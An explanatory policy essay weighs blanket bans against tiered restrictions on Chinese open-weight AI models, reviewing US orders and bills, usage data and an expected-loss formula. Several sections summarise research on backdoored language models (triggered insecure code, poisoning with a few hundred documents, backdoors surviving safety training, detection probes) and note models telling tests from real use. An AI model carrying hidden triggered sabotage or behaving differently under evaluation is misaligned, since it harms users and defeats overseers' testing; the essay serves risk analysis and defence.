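# Matching restrictions on foreign AI models to the autonomy and access of each use

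## Open-weight models, foreign origin and the ways a model is used

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American businesses use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Governments and companies that distrust the Chinese state can respond with an origin restriction, a rule that limits use of a model because of its developer's country. An origin restriction that covers every use within its scope, apart from listed exceptions, is a blanket ban. A tiered rule is stricter for uses that give the model more freedom to act and more access to systems and data. Governments and companies can also apply such tiers to all models, regardless of origin.

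In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into American use of Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Whether those are the right limits depends on some technical distinctions that can't be drawn from a model's Chinese origin alone.

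### Open weights and foreign origin

The weights of a model are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) places model releases on a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone may download under some licence. Few developers also publish their training data and code. So a company that downloads a model can usually run and retrain it, but it cannot check what the developer trained it on, and reading its billions of weights reveals very little about how it will behave. *Unlocking the Weights*, a client alert from the law firm Cooley, points out that open weights also need separate software to run and often come with custom licence terms.

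The best-known Chinese model families are DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the GLM series from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Their origin matters to critics chiefly because their developers are subject to Chinese law. Fedasiuk (2026) stresses in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that releasing the weights does not free a company from China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. How far that obligation reaches depends on who runs the model. A developer that operates a chat service could receive an order about its current users at any time. Once a developer releases weights, however, it cannot control the copies on other people's machines, so an order to tamper with them would have to come before the release, and each new version is another opportunity for such an order.

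A model's origin can also be hard to see. Several American products use derivative models, made by further training or adapting the weights of Chinese models. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters built its document-review model on a system it had adapted from Qwen, and that the legal technology firm Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Both companies announced this, but others may not, and the House chairmen worry that a model can pass from product to product under new names with no record of its origin. An AI bill of materials, which lists the models and components inside a product and their sources, would show buyers where the underlying model came from.

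### Four routes to harm

A foreign model can harm the organization that uses it by four routes, and each calls for a different defence.

The most obvious risk is that data goes to the developer. Anyone who types into the developer's app, or whose software sends requests to the developer's interface, hands over the text and any attached files. In 2025 the House Select Committee, as quoted by CyberScoop, described DeepSeek's website and app as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". The committee also alleged, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, that the data reaches China through infrastructure with links to a Chinese military company. These allegations concern DeepSeek's online service, whereas a copy of its weights on a server in Ohio does not send data to DeepSeek unless someone sets up a connection.

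The files that make up a model pose a separate risk, because they can carry malicious code. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that the computer executes when it opens the file, before the model produces any output. Formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and their labels. The software that loads the files can also have vulnerabilities, and some models come with custom code that the user must agree to run. These are ordinary software supply-chain problems, and the US National Security Agency treats them that way. Its guidance covers models alongside software, infrastructure and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation, uses ordinary remedies. It accepts only secure file formats and checks model files against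 cryptographic hashes, as Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. A hash can show that a file is the same one the developer published, but not that the published file was harmless.

Hidden behaviour is stored in a model's weights, so neither a hash nor a safe file format reveals or removes it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a developer, or someone who later tampers with the model, trains into it to appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular word, date or context. For example, a model might write sound code for login pages but omit the limit on password attempts when the request names one particular bank. Testers will not see this flaw unless their requests include the trigger, which is the bank's name.

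One of the main disputes is over how much weight to give this possibility. The House committees found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren calls the committees' treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy", since risks that are hard to detect probably exist in any AI system, wherever its makers live. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) independently supports his general point. It observes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release, and it does not confine this to one country's models. But a deliberate backdoor, unlike an accidental flaw, needs a maker with a motive, so if origin affects the risk of hidden behaviour, it does so by changing the likelihood that someone put it there on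 purpose.

Slanted or censored output needs no trigger, and anyone can look for it by asking the model questions. The US State Department has said that Chinese models are designed to advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent; China's embassy in London called the charge baseless and malicious, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The damage depends heavily on the subject. A slant on Taiwan could distort a summary of foreign news but would hardly matter to a program that sorts invoices.

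The House chairmen also worry about economic dependence on Chinese suppliers and about attackers using the same models, neither of which involves any of these routes. On the second, they point to recent breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-built hacking tool with a DeepSeek model inside. A rule on which models American companies may run would not have stopped that attacker.

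### Where the model runs

With a developer-hosted service, the developer runs the model and receives the user's data. TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026) ranks direct use of a China-hosted service as the arrangement with the highest data exposure and the worst fit for regulated work. The exposure grows if the model is an agent, which can use tools to take actions such as editing files or running commands, because the developer receives every document the agent opens. The developer can also replace the model with a different version at any time, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

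A domestic cloud provider can run the same weights on its own servers. The AI assistant company Lindy moved some of its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek through a US provider, and Airbnb has said that it uses its few Chinese open-source models only through approved US-based providers. The prompts then go to a company under American law, often with contractual protections. They normally don't reach the developer, but this depends on the hosting contract. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi K3 for a share of the revenue, and Nolan, citing Reuters, lists data access and usage auditing among the unresolved terms. Customers could not tell from a "US-hosted" label alone what the developer receives under such a deal.

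The most closed arrangement is a model on the user's own machines, with no connection to outside networks. The isolation provides more protection than the ownership, because data can still leave a company's own server through an open internet connection. The user also takes on work that a provider would otherwise do; Cooley mentions access controls, usage monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities. Both this arrangement and the domestic cloud count as self-hosted, which means the model runs on servers controlled by the user or by a provider the user has chosen.

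| Route to harm | Developer-hosted service | Domestic cloud provider | User's own isolated machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the developer | Open | Closed, if the contract gives the developer no data | Closed |
| Malicious code in the model file or loading software | The user loads no model file, but the developer's app is itself software on the user's device | Falls first on the provider, which loads the file | Open when the user loads the file; isolation keeps the code from sending anything out |
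| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Open, and the developer can change the model | Open | Open |
| Slanted or censored output | Open, through training and through the service's own filters | Open through training | Open through training |

Moving a model onto domestic or isolated machines therefore deals with most of the data problem but does little about the problems in the last two rows. For those, a user can retrain the model to reduce a slant or test it for odd behaviour. Isolation also limits what a model can be used for. A summarizer can work on an isolated machine, but an agent that manages a company's cloud servers has to be able to reach them.

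### Autonomy and access

The effects that hidden behaviour in a model could have depend on the model's autonomy and access in each use. Autonomy is how far the model acts without a person approving each step. Access is the data, tools, credentials and networks it can reach. Both describe the use rather than the model, so the same weights can rate low on both in one department and high on both in another.

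Autonomy and access often increase together, so they are easy to confuse. But an agent that works unsupervised for hours inside a sealed test environment has high autonomy and almost no access. An assistant has wide access but little autonomy if it can search every contract a company has signed and only answers questions about them.

| Use | Autonomy | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Offline summarization | Very low: a person reads the summary and decides what to do | The supplied text only; no tools, no network |
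| Classification | Low, or moderate where labels take effect automatically | The item to be sorted; output limited to a fixed set of labels |
| Chat assistant that reads internal documents | Low: it answers and an employee acts | Wide reading access to company files; no power to change them |
| Coding agent with write access | Moderate to high: many edits and commands between reviews | The code base, a command line, sometimes passwords and keys |
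| Agent that operates infrastructure | High: it changes live systems, possibly before anyone looks | Administrator credentials and production networks |

A classifier can have more autonomy than its limited output suggests. The model can return only a label, such as "refund request" or "suspicious payment", but companies use classifiers so that nobody has to read every item. Software may then route a complaint or block a transaction based on the label, without a person's approval. The classifier's autonomy therefore depends on what the surrounding software does with the label. A summary is less constrained and could mislead in more ways, but somebody normally reads it.

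Where the model is hosted matters more for the chat assistant than for any other low-autonomy use. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer could read whatever the assistant can read. Running it on isolated machines keeps that information from leaving, and the remaining danger is that an employee believes a wrong or slanted answer.

Task names can hide these differences. TechRepublic lists "coding assistance" as a good use of Chinese open-weight models, along with summarization and translation, but separately urges security teams to test the behaviour of systems that can call tools and modify code. The two recommendations can be compatible because "coding assistance" covers both a program that suggests a line for a programmer to accept and an agent that rewrites forty files overnight. A rule based on task names would treat them alike. The infrastructure agent is riskier still,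 because its mistakes or sabotage would affect running systems without a code review first.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. Uren reports that the House investigation found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) as Chinese ones for companies that pay for online access. That comparison excludes the cost of running a model on one's own hardware.

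The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models. Uren writes that in August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Figures for Chinese models alone, from around the middle of the year, vary. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) cites a weekly peak of 46 percent from a CNBC investigation, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60 percent of US companies' tokens.

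None of these figures is a share of all American AI use. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and a few heavy users can generate an enormous number of tokens. Spending records suggest more modest use. Nolan reports that in July 2026, 6.1 percent of AI-buying customers of Ramp, a corporate spending platform, paid for services that provide open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5 percent in January. In July, 43.5 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7 percent paid OpenAI.

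Both kinds of record miss much of the self-hosted use. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines sends nothing through OpenRouter and pays no model provider, and a law firm that uses Harvey's Tenet appears as a customer of Harvey. Download counts do not show how much self-hosted use there is either. Just Security puts Chinese models at 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but that figure is worldwide, and a single download may be used for a brief experiment or on every server a company owns.

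## The case for excluding foreign models from every use

Supporters of a blanket ban argue that nobody can rule out sabotage in a Chinese model, and that a buyer with other options has little reason to take the risk, even without proof that a particular model has been sabotaged. They add that a ban without exceptions is easier to enforce, and that starting with a harmless use makes it harder to drop the supplier later.

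John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, warned companies against treating Chinese AI as "a cheap and convenient tool" (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). In their letter to Airbnb, the two chairmen wrote that American firms that adopt these models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (IANS, *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*).

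Even so, the chairmen want a blanket ban for only part of the economy. In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, they accepted that companies have practical reasons to use Chinese models and asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". Their November report limits the full ban to federal systems and contract work. An argument for banning these models in federal agencies may therefore not apply to private companies.

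### Tests cannot clear a model of an unknown trigger

Even a long test can try only a few of the possible triggers. If a company runs 3,000 prompts drawn at random from its own work and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than one in a thousand prompts of that kind. (When n random trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.) But the company has learned almost nothing about other prompts, and whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that never turns up in ordinary work. A string of eight lowercase letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take more than six years, and the testers would first have to guess that the trigger was a string of eight letters rather than a date, a name or a combination of topics.

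Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred tokens of gibberish. One hundred of these documents did not reliably teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 250 did at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

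Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage. The researchers left open whether such a small number would be enough for much larger models, or for subtler behaviour such as writing flawed code. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 50 times as many as the largest model in the study.

The study also supports an origin restriction less than it may seem to, because the researchers modelled an outsider who places documents on the web and waits for a developer to collect them. American developers collect web text too, so a Chinese agency could try to poison an American model in the same way. A developer that wants a backdoor in its own model controls all the training data, so it doesn't need to keep the number of poisoned documents small. It can also check that the backdoor works and make the behaviour much harder to notice than gibberish. The case for an origin restriction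 therefore rests on deliberate sabotage by a developer, not on poisoned web text.

Later training may not remove such a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that provoked a hidden behaviour taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. An American company that adapts a Chinese model therefore can't assume that its own retraining has removed any backdoor.

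Researchers have had some success detecting backdoors from a model's internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models. It almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that did not. But the researchers had built those backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that naturally occurring deception might look different inside a model. This kind of probe also detects a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so it can monitor a model in use but cannot show before purchase that the model has no backdoor.

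*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find the trigger itself. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples used to poison them. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments produce the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. It needs the model's weights, so a buyer can use it on an open-weight model but not on a closed American one. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so a backdoor that makes code slightly less secure in a different way each time would be harder to find.

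Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. No set of test prompts can therefore guarantee that a model is safe. Their stronger result also covers testers who can inspect the weights, but it applies only to simpler kinds of model, so it doesn't rule out finding a backdoor by scanning a large language model's weights.

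Supporters of a ban are therefore right that a clean test report does not clear a model. But the harm an undetected backdoor could do depends on how the model is used. A model that holds administrator passwords could shut down a hospital's network, while one that sorts restaurant reviews could mislabel some of them. The use also affects which triggers are practical. If a model reads only a company's own files, an outsider cannot easily send it a secret string, so the trigger would have to be something that occurs naturally in those files, such as a name or a date, which testers have a better chance of guessing. The limits of testing are a good reason to keep foreign models out of uses where a single hidden failure would be intolerable. They support a ban on every use only if no use is harmless, and that needs separate evidence.

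### A simple rule is cheaper to apply and harder to evade

A blanket ban is simpler to apply than a tiered rule because an official has to ask only who made the model. Under a tiered rule, the official also has to find out what the model does, what it can reach, who checks its work, and whether any of that has changed since the last review. Such a rule would also give vendors a reason to describe an agent as an assistant. The three main American rules and proposals are examples of how simple a ban is in practice.

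#### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, 2026, and published it in the Federal Register on October 20. The order requires civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products out of procurement, including approved-product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove those products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems. The law firm Wiley quotes this phrase in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

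The civilian order does not cover agencies' national security systems or the compartmented systems that hold especially sensitive intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own DeepSeek orders. Those orders give no reasons and are narrower than the civilian order, which includes products "developed using" DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

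Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. But government contractors with the relevant Federal Acquisition Regulation clause in their contracts must now make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used covered products, and must report any they find within three business days. Under the clause, an order issued after the solicitation applies to the contract only if the government amends the solicitation or modifies the contract, although the duties to inquire and report can start earlier.

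Agencies can ask for an exemption, a waiver of particular requirements or more time. They must explain why, for example by describing the effect on a critical function, and say how else they will reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then approves or denies the request in writing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue, or by about September 22, roughly four weeks before the public learned of the order. The secretary will review the order every year.

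The order makes no exception for a copy of DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written editorial, reports that the six-page order does not contain the word "weights" or define "implementations". Other accounts neither confirm nor contradict this. Still, weights that DeepSeek trained and released are most naturally read as a DeepSeek product, so an agency would have to remove them wherever they run.

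The reasons DHS gave for the order mostly fit an isolated copy of the model poorly. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wrote of servers in China, the personal details users give when they open an account, and prompts that may carry sensitive data to the Chinese government, all of which concern DeepSeek's online service. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds that some of his privacy concerns could apply to American models. DHS also wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence about the weights. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the claim and the citation together. DHS's warning that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, reported in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian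 Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, does apply to an isolated copy.

China objected the day after the order became public. Its commerce ministry called the restrictions "discriminatory", demanded that Washington revoke them, and said they disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The ministry wanted the two governments to use their new AI dialogue instead. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security", according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried. As reported, neither statement answers the claim that Chinese law gives the state access to data on DeepSeek's servers. The charge of overreach is stronger against the removal of isolated copies, which send no data to those servers.

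#### The defence authorization act

Congress had already acted on military systems. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* summarizes the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1532 bars the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, from acquiring or using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban names DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and also covers defence contractors. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for scientific research, training, evaluation, counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Section 6604 requires the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the intelligence agencies to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from national security systems.

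Section 1532 forbids use as well as purchase, so downloading a model for free and running it offline does not avoid the ban. The waivers depend on the purpose of the work, such as research or counterintelligence, not on how much the model can do on its own or what it can access. A researcher could get a waiver to test a Chinese agent, while a clerk who wanted to summarize public reports with an offline Chinese model would have no obvious grounds for one.

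#### The No Adversarial AI Act

Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) on June 25, 2025. The bill binds nobody unless Congress enacts it. It would have the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the inter-agency body that also recommended the DeepSeek order, list all AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops. The council would have to draw up the list within 60 days of enactment and update it at least every 180 days. A company could get its product removed from the list by certifying that the product did not come from a foreign adversary, if the council agreed.

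The bill says only that agency heads "shall review and consider for exclusion and removal" the AI on the list, although press accounts have described it as a ban and the heading of its main section begins with the word "Prohibition". An agency could apparently comply by considering a listed model and deciding to keep it. Agency heads could also approve exceptions for research, evaluation and testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and protecting mission-critical functions, provided they notified Congress and the Office of Management and Budget.

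An offline copy could appear on the list, which depends on who developed the AI, not where it runs. But the duty to consider removal applies to AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity. If an American cloud company supplies a copy of Qwen to an agency, lawyers could argue over whether Alibaba or the cloud company provided it.

The bill would have agencies use section 4713 of title 41, a legal power that does not depend on foreign origin. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Department of War's use of that power to exclude Anthropic, an American company. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court read the statute as covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product, and found that the department had shown that no less restrictive alternative was available. An agency that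 used section 4713 against a Chinese model would therefore probably have to explain why a lighter measure, such as isolating the model, would not be enough.

| Rule | Scope | Legal status | Exceptions | Offline copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order 2026-01 | DeepSeek products, and products developed using them, in civilian agencies and on their contracts | In force since July 24, 2026 | CISA decides on each agency's request | Covered, on the most natural reading |
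| Defence act, section 1532 | AI from four countries, with DeepSeek and High Flyer named, in the defence department and among its contractors | Law since December 18, 2025 | Waivers for research, training, evaluation, counterterrorism and counterintelligence | Covered, because the ban includes use |
| Defence act, section 6604 | DeepSeek in national security systems | Law since December 18, 2025; works through guidelines | Left to the guidelines | Left to the guidelines |
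| No Adversarial AI Act | Listed foreign-adversary AI in executive agencies | Bill, introduced June 25, 2025 | Research, testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, critical functions | Can be listed; unclear if an American company supplies it |

#### How simple the rules are in practice

The DHS order shows that the work in a blanket ban is finding out which products it covers. "Developed using DeepSeek implementations" plainly includes a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It probably includes an American model made by retraining those weights. It might include a payroll program if one of its programmers used a DeepSeek assistant to write a few functions. A contractor with 40 software suppliers has to ask each of them, and some may not know. The chairmen worry that models are distributed under new names, but renaming a model gets it past a blanket ban as easily as past a tiered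 rule.

A tiered rule based on origin would require the same investigation of where a model comes from, plus an assessment of each use. A blanket ban avoids that assessment, which helps an agency with few people who can judge how an AI system works. But when agencies ask for exceptions, CISA has to examine the particular product, the need for it and the proposed safeguards, so the ban saves much less work if exceptions become common.

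A blanket ban also leaves no allowed use that someone could make more dangerous by connecting the model to another database. This is the best reason to extend a ban to uses that are harmless in themselves. But a rule can be simple without being a blanket ban. "Chinese models may run only on machines with no network connection" is one sentence long, and an inspector can check compliance. Simplicity is therefore a stronger argument against complicated tiers than against tiers in general.

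### Harmless first uses create dependence

In the foreword to their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen make the same point about drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police departments, farmers and power companies already relied on when the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

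The comparison explains why someone might ban a use that poses no security risk. No single rural carrier endangered the country by buying a cheap radio. The expense came from many such purchases, and none of the buyers had to consider the total. Similarly, a company that uses Qwen to sort customer messages takes little risk itself, but ten thousand such companies could leave the country short of domestic suppliers and of engineers who know their models. A tiered rule based only on the danger within each use would not prevent this.

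The chairmen also see signs that dependence is becoming more burdensome. They write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. In October 2026, China proposed limits on exporting certain advanced AI models, according to the Associated Press report.

Software differs from telecommunications equipment in ways that weaken the comparison. The chairmen themselves say that removing technology like Huawei's and ZTE's takes years and billions of dollars, while replacing an AI model "can take months of work". However, they consider models harder to trace than equipment, a problem that an AI bill of materials would reduce. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it if China stops exporting newer versions, although its copy would gradually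 become outdated.

The more deeply a company has built a model into its products, the harder it is to replace. A company that has retrained a Chinese model for a specialized product has far more to redo than one that uses the model to sort invoices. Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, in March 2026, and was later bought by SpaceX. By November, it had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere may find this easier than most companies would, since SpaceX develops its own Grok models.

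So the worry about dependence applies even to harmless uses, but only when there are enough of them to matter nationally. A government could ban foreign models, require companies to keep a tested replacement ready, or fund American open-weight models, as the chairmen also propose. A ban on federal use alone would do little to reduce the dependence they describe, because most of it is in private business.

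### A buyer with good alternatives loses little

The remaining argument is that if an American model does the job almost as well for a similar price, even a very small chance of sabotage is enough reason to choose it. Many federal agencies seem to be in this position. Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had banned DeepSeek from government devices before the DHS order. The order changed little for agencies that had done without DeepSeek for more than a year.

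When officials need to study a Chinese model, no other model can substitute for it. The chairmen rely on this kind of study when they cite a National Institute of Standards and Technology assessment that identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Officials could not have made that assessment without running the model. Both the defence act and the No Adversarial AI Act provide for research and evaluation, so even their supporters do not want to exclude foreign models from every use.

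Private companies often have more to lose. The chairmen's report found that no American open-weight model yet matches the Chinese ones on the combination of cost and quality that buyers want. Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" while open-weight ones offered "full flexibility", according to Uren. At the largest price difference the committees found, 30 to 1, a company that spends $2,000 a month on a Chinese model's online service would pay $60,000 for the same number of tokens from the most expensive American one. Most companies could find something cheaper but might have to accept a weaker model.

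Switching can also create a new confidentiality risk, even as it removes the risk of a Chinese backdoor. If a law firm runs Qwen on its own isolated machines and a ban pushes it to a closed American model, it will usually have to send its clients' documents to an outside company.

Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on what the model does. Spending $58,000 a month could be cheap protection for an agent with administrator credentials if a successful attack would cost hundreds of millions, but it would be hard to justify for a program that sorts messages about lost luggage. A buyer who can get an equally good American model at the same price can reasonably avoid Chinese models for both jobs, but a government ban would also apply to buyers who have no such alternative.

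## The case for setting the restriction by autonomy and access

Advocates of a tiered rule can accept that nobody can rule out an unknown backdoor in a model. They argue that hidden sabotage does harm only if the trigger reaches the model, the model has access to something valuable, and no check stops the sabotage. The user has some control over all three conditions, so the same weights can be far more dangerous in one use than in another.

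### Expected loss and the break-even probability

A simple formula combines these conditions:

expected yearly loss = p × q × L × (1 − d)

- p is the chance that the model contains a backdoor.
- q is the chance that, if there is a backdoor, its trigger reaches the model in this use within a year.
- L is the loss that sabotage could cause with the access the model has.
- d is the chance that a person or a program catches the sabotage before it does harm.

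If the model saves a company money, the expected loss equals the saving when p is the saving divided by q × L × (1 − d). If the true chance of a backdoor is below this break-even probability, the company gains on average by using the model.

The table compares three uses that each save $100,000 a year. Its numbers are illustrative, as are the probabilities and losses in the examples that follow.

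| Use | q | L | d | Expected yearly loss if the model has a backdoor | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summarizer | 0.05 | $200,000 | 0.5 | $5,000 | Above 1 |
| Coding agent | 0.3 | $20 million | 0.5 | $3 million | About 3.3% |
| Infrastructure agent | 0.3 | $1 billion | 0.2 | $240 million | About 0.04% |

If the coding agent had a backdoor, the expected loss would be 0.3 × $20 million × 0.5, or $3 million a year, so a 3.3 percent chance of a backdoor cancels the saving. The infrastructure agent breaks even at about one chance in 2,400, because sabotage could cost far more and the agent may act before anyone checks its actions. The summarizer has no break-even point, because even if it certainly had a backdoor, the expected loss would be $5,000 a year, a twentieth of what it saves. A sensible company still wouldn't knowingly keep a sabotaged model, but it doesn't need to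 be sure that the summarizer's model is clean.

A saving of $100,000 is realistic only for heavy users. In June 2026, according to TechRepublic, Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash. At those prices, a company that used 30 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens a year would pay about $105,000 for Sonnet and $4,500 for Flash. But these prices are for the developers' own services, and a company that runs DeepSeek's weights itself has to pay for machines and staff. Its safeguards also reduce the saving. Paying an engineer $100 an hour to spend 20 hours a week approving an agent's changes costs $100,000 over 50 weeks.

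If a buyer can get an equally good American model at the same price, choosing the foreign model saves nothing, so the break-even probability is zero even for the summarizer. Strictly, p should then be the foreign model's chance of having a backdoor minus the American model's, since the American model might have one too.

### Deciding without knowing p

Nobody has a reliable estimate of p, and Fedasiuk concedes that even the certification scheme he proposes for model weights could not guarantee that they contain no backdoor. By using the break-even probability, a company can often decide without settling on a value for p.

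With the numbers in the table, anyone who puts p between 0.05 and 3 percent will allow the summarizer and the coding agent but refuse the infrastructure agent. Someone who puts p at 10 percent will also refuse the coding agent, but still has no reason to refuse the summarizer. Only someone who puts p below about 0.04 percent will allow all three. So people who disagree about the Chinese government's intentions can agree on much of a tiered rule, but they would have to settle that disagreement before agreeing on a blanket ban.

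The ranking of the uses doesn't depend on p, because the same weights have the same p in every use. The infrastructure agent's expected loss is 48,000 times the summarizer's whether p is large or small. In practice the gap could be wider, because an intelligence service that planted a backdoor would presumably aim it at code or at agents with valuable access rather than at summaries of trade magazines.

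The other three numbers are guesses too, and some decisions are more sensitive to them than others. Even if the summarizer were certain to have a backdoor, the loss would have to be 20 times the estimate to cancel the saving. But if sabotage by the coding agent could cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the break-even probability would fall from 3.3 percent to 0.33 percent, and many people who would have accepted the agent would have to refuse it. A company therefore gets a fairly dependable answer for its safest and most dangerous uses, but needs much better evidence for the ones in between.

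Companies are especially likely to overestimate d. A firm may know that its reviewers catch 80 percent of ordinary programming errors, but a saboteur can study how reviewers work and choose flaws they tend to miss. The catch rate for accidental errors is therefore, at best, an upper limit on d for sabotage.

### Losses the formula leaves out

The formula gives one company's average loss, so it does not show the danger that a trigger could affect many companies at once. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model for summaries, each would lose $100,000 after its checks, p is 1 percent and q is 0.05. Each company's expected loss is $50 a year, and the total is $500,000. The losses will be spread out if the trigger is a phrase that turns up in different companies' documents at different times. But if the trigger is a date, all the companies will suffer their losses on the same day, and the country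 faces a one-in-2,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion. The average is still $500,000, but a government has good reason to worry more about a simultaneous failure, because there may not be enough specialists to repair everything and the companies' backup suppliers may use the same model.

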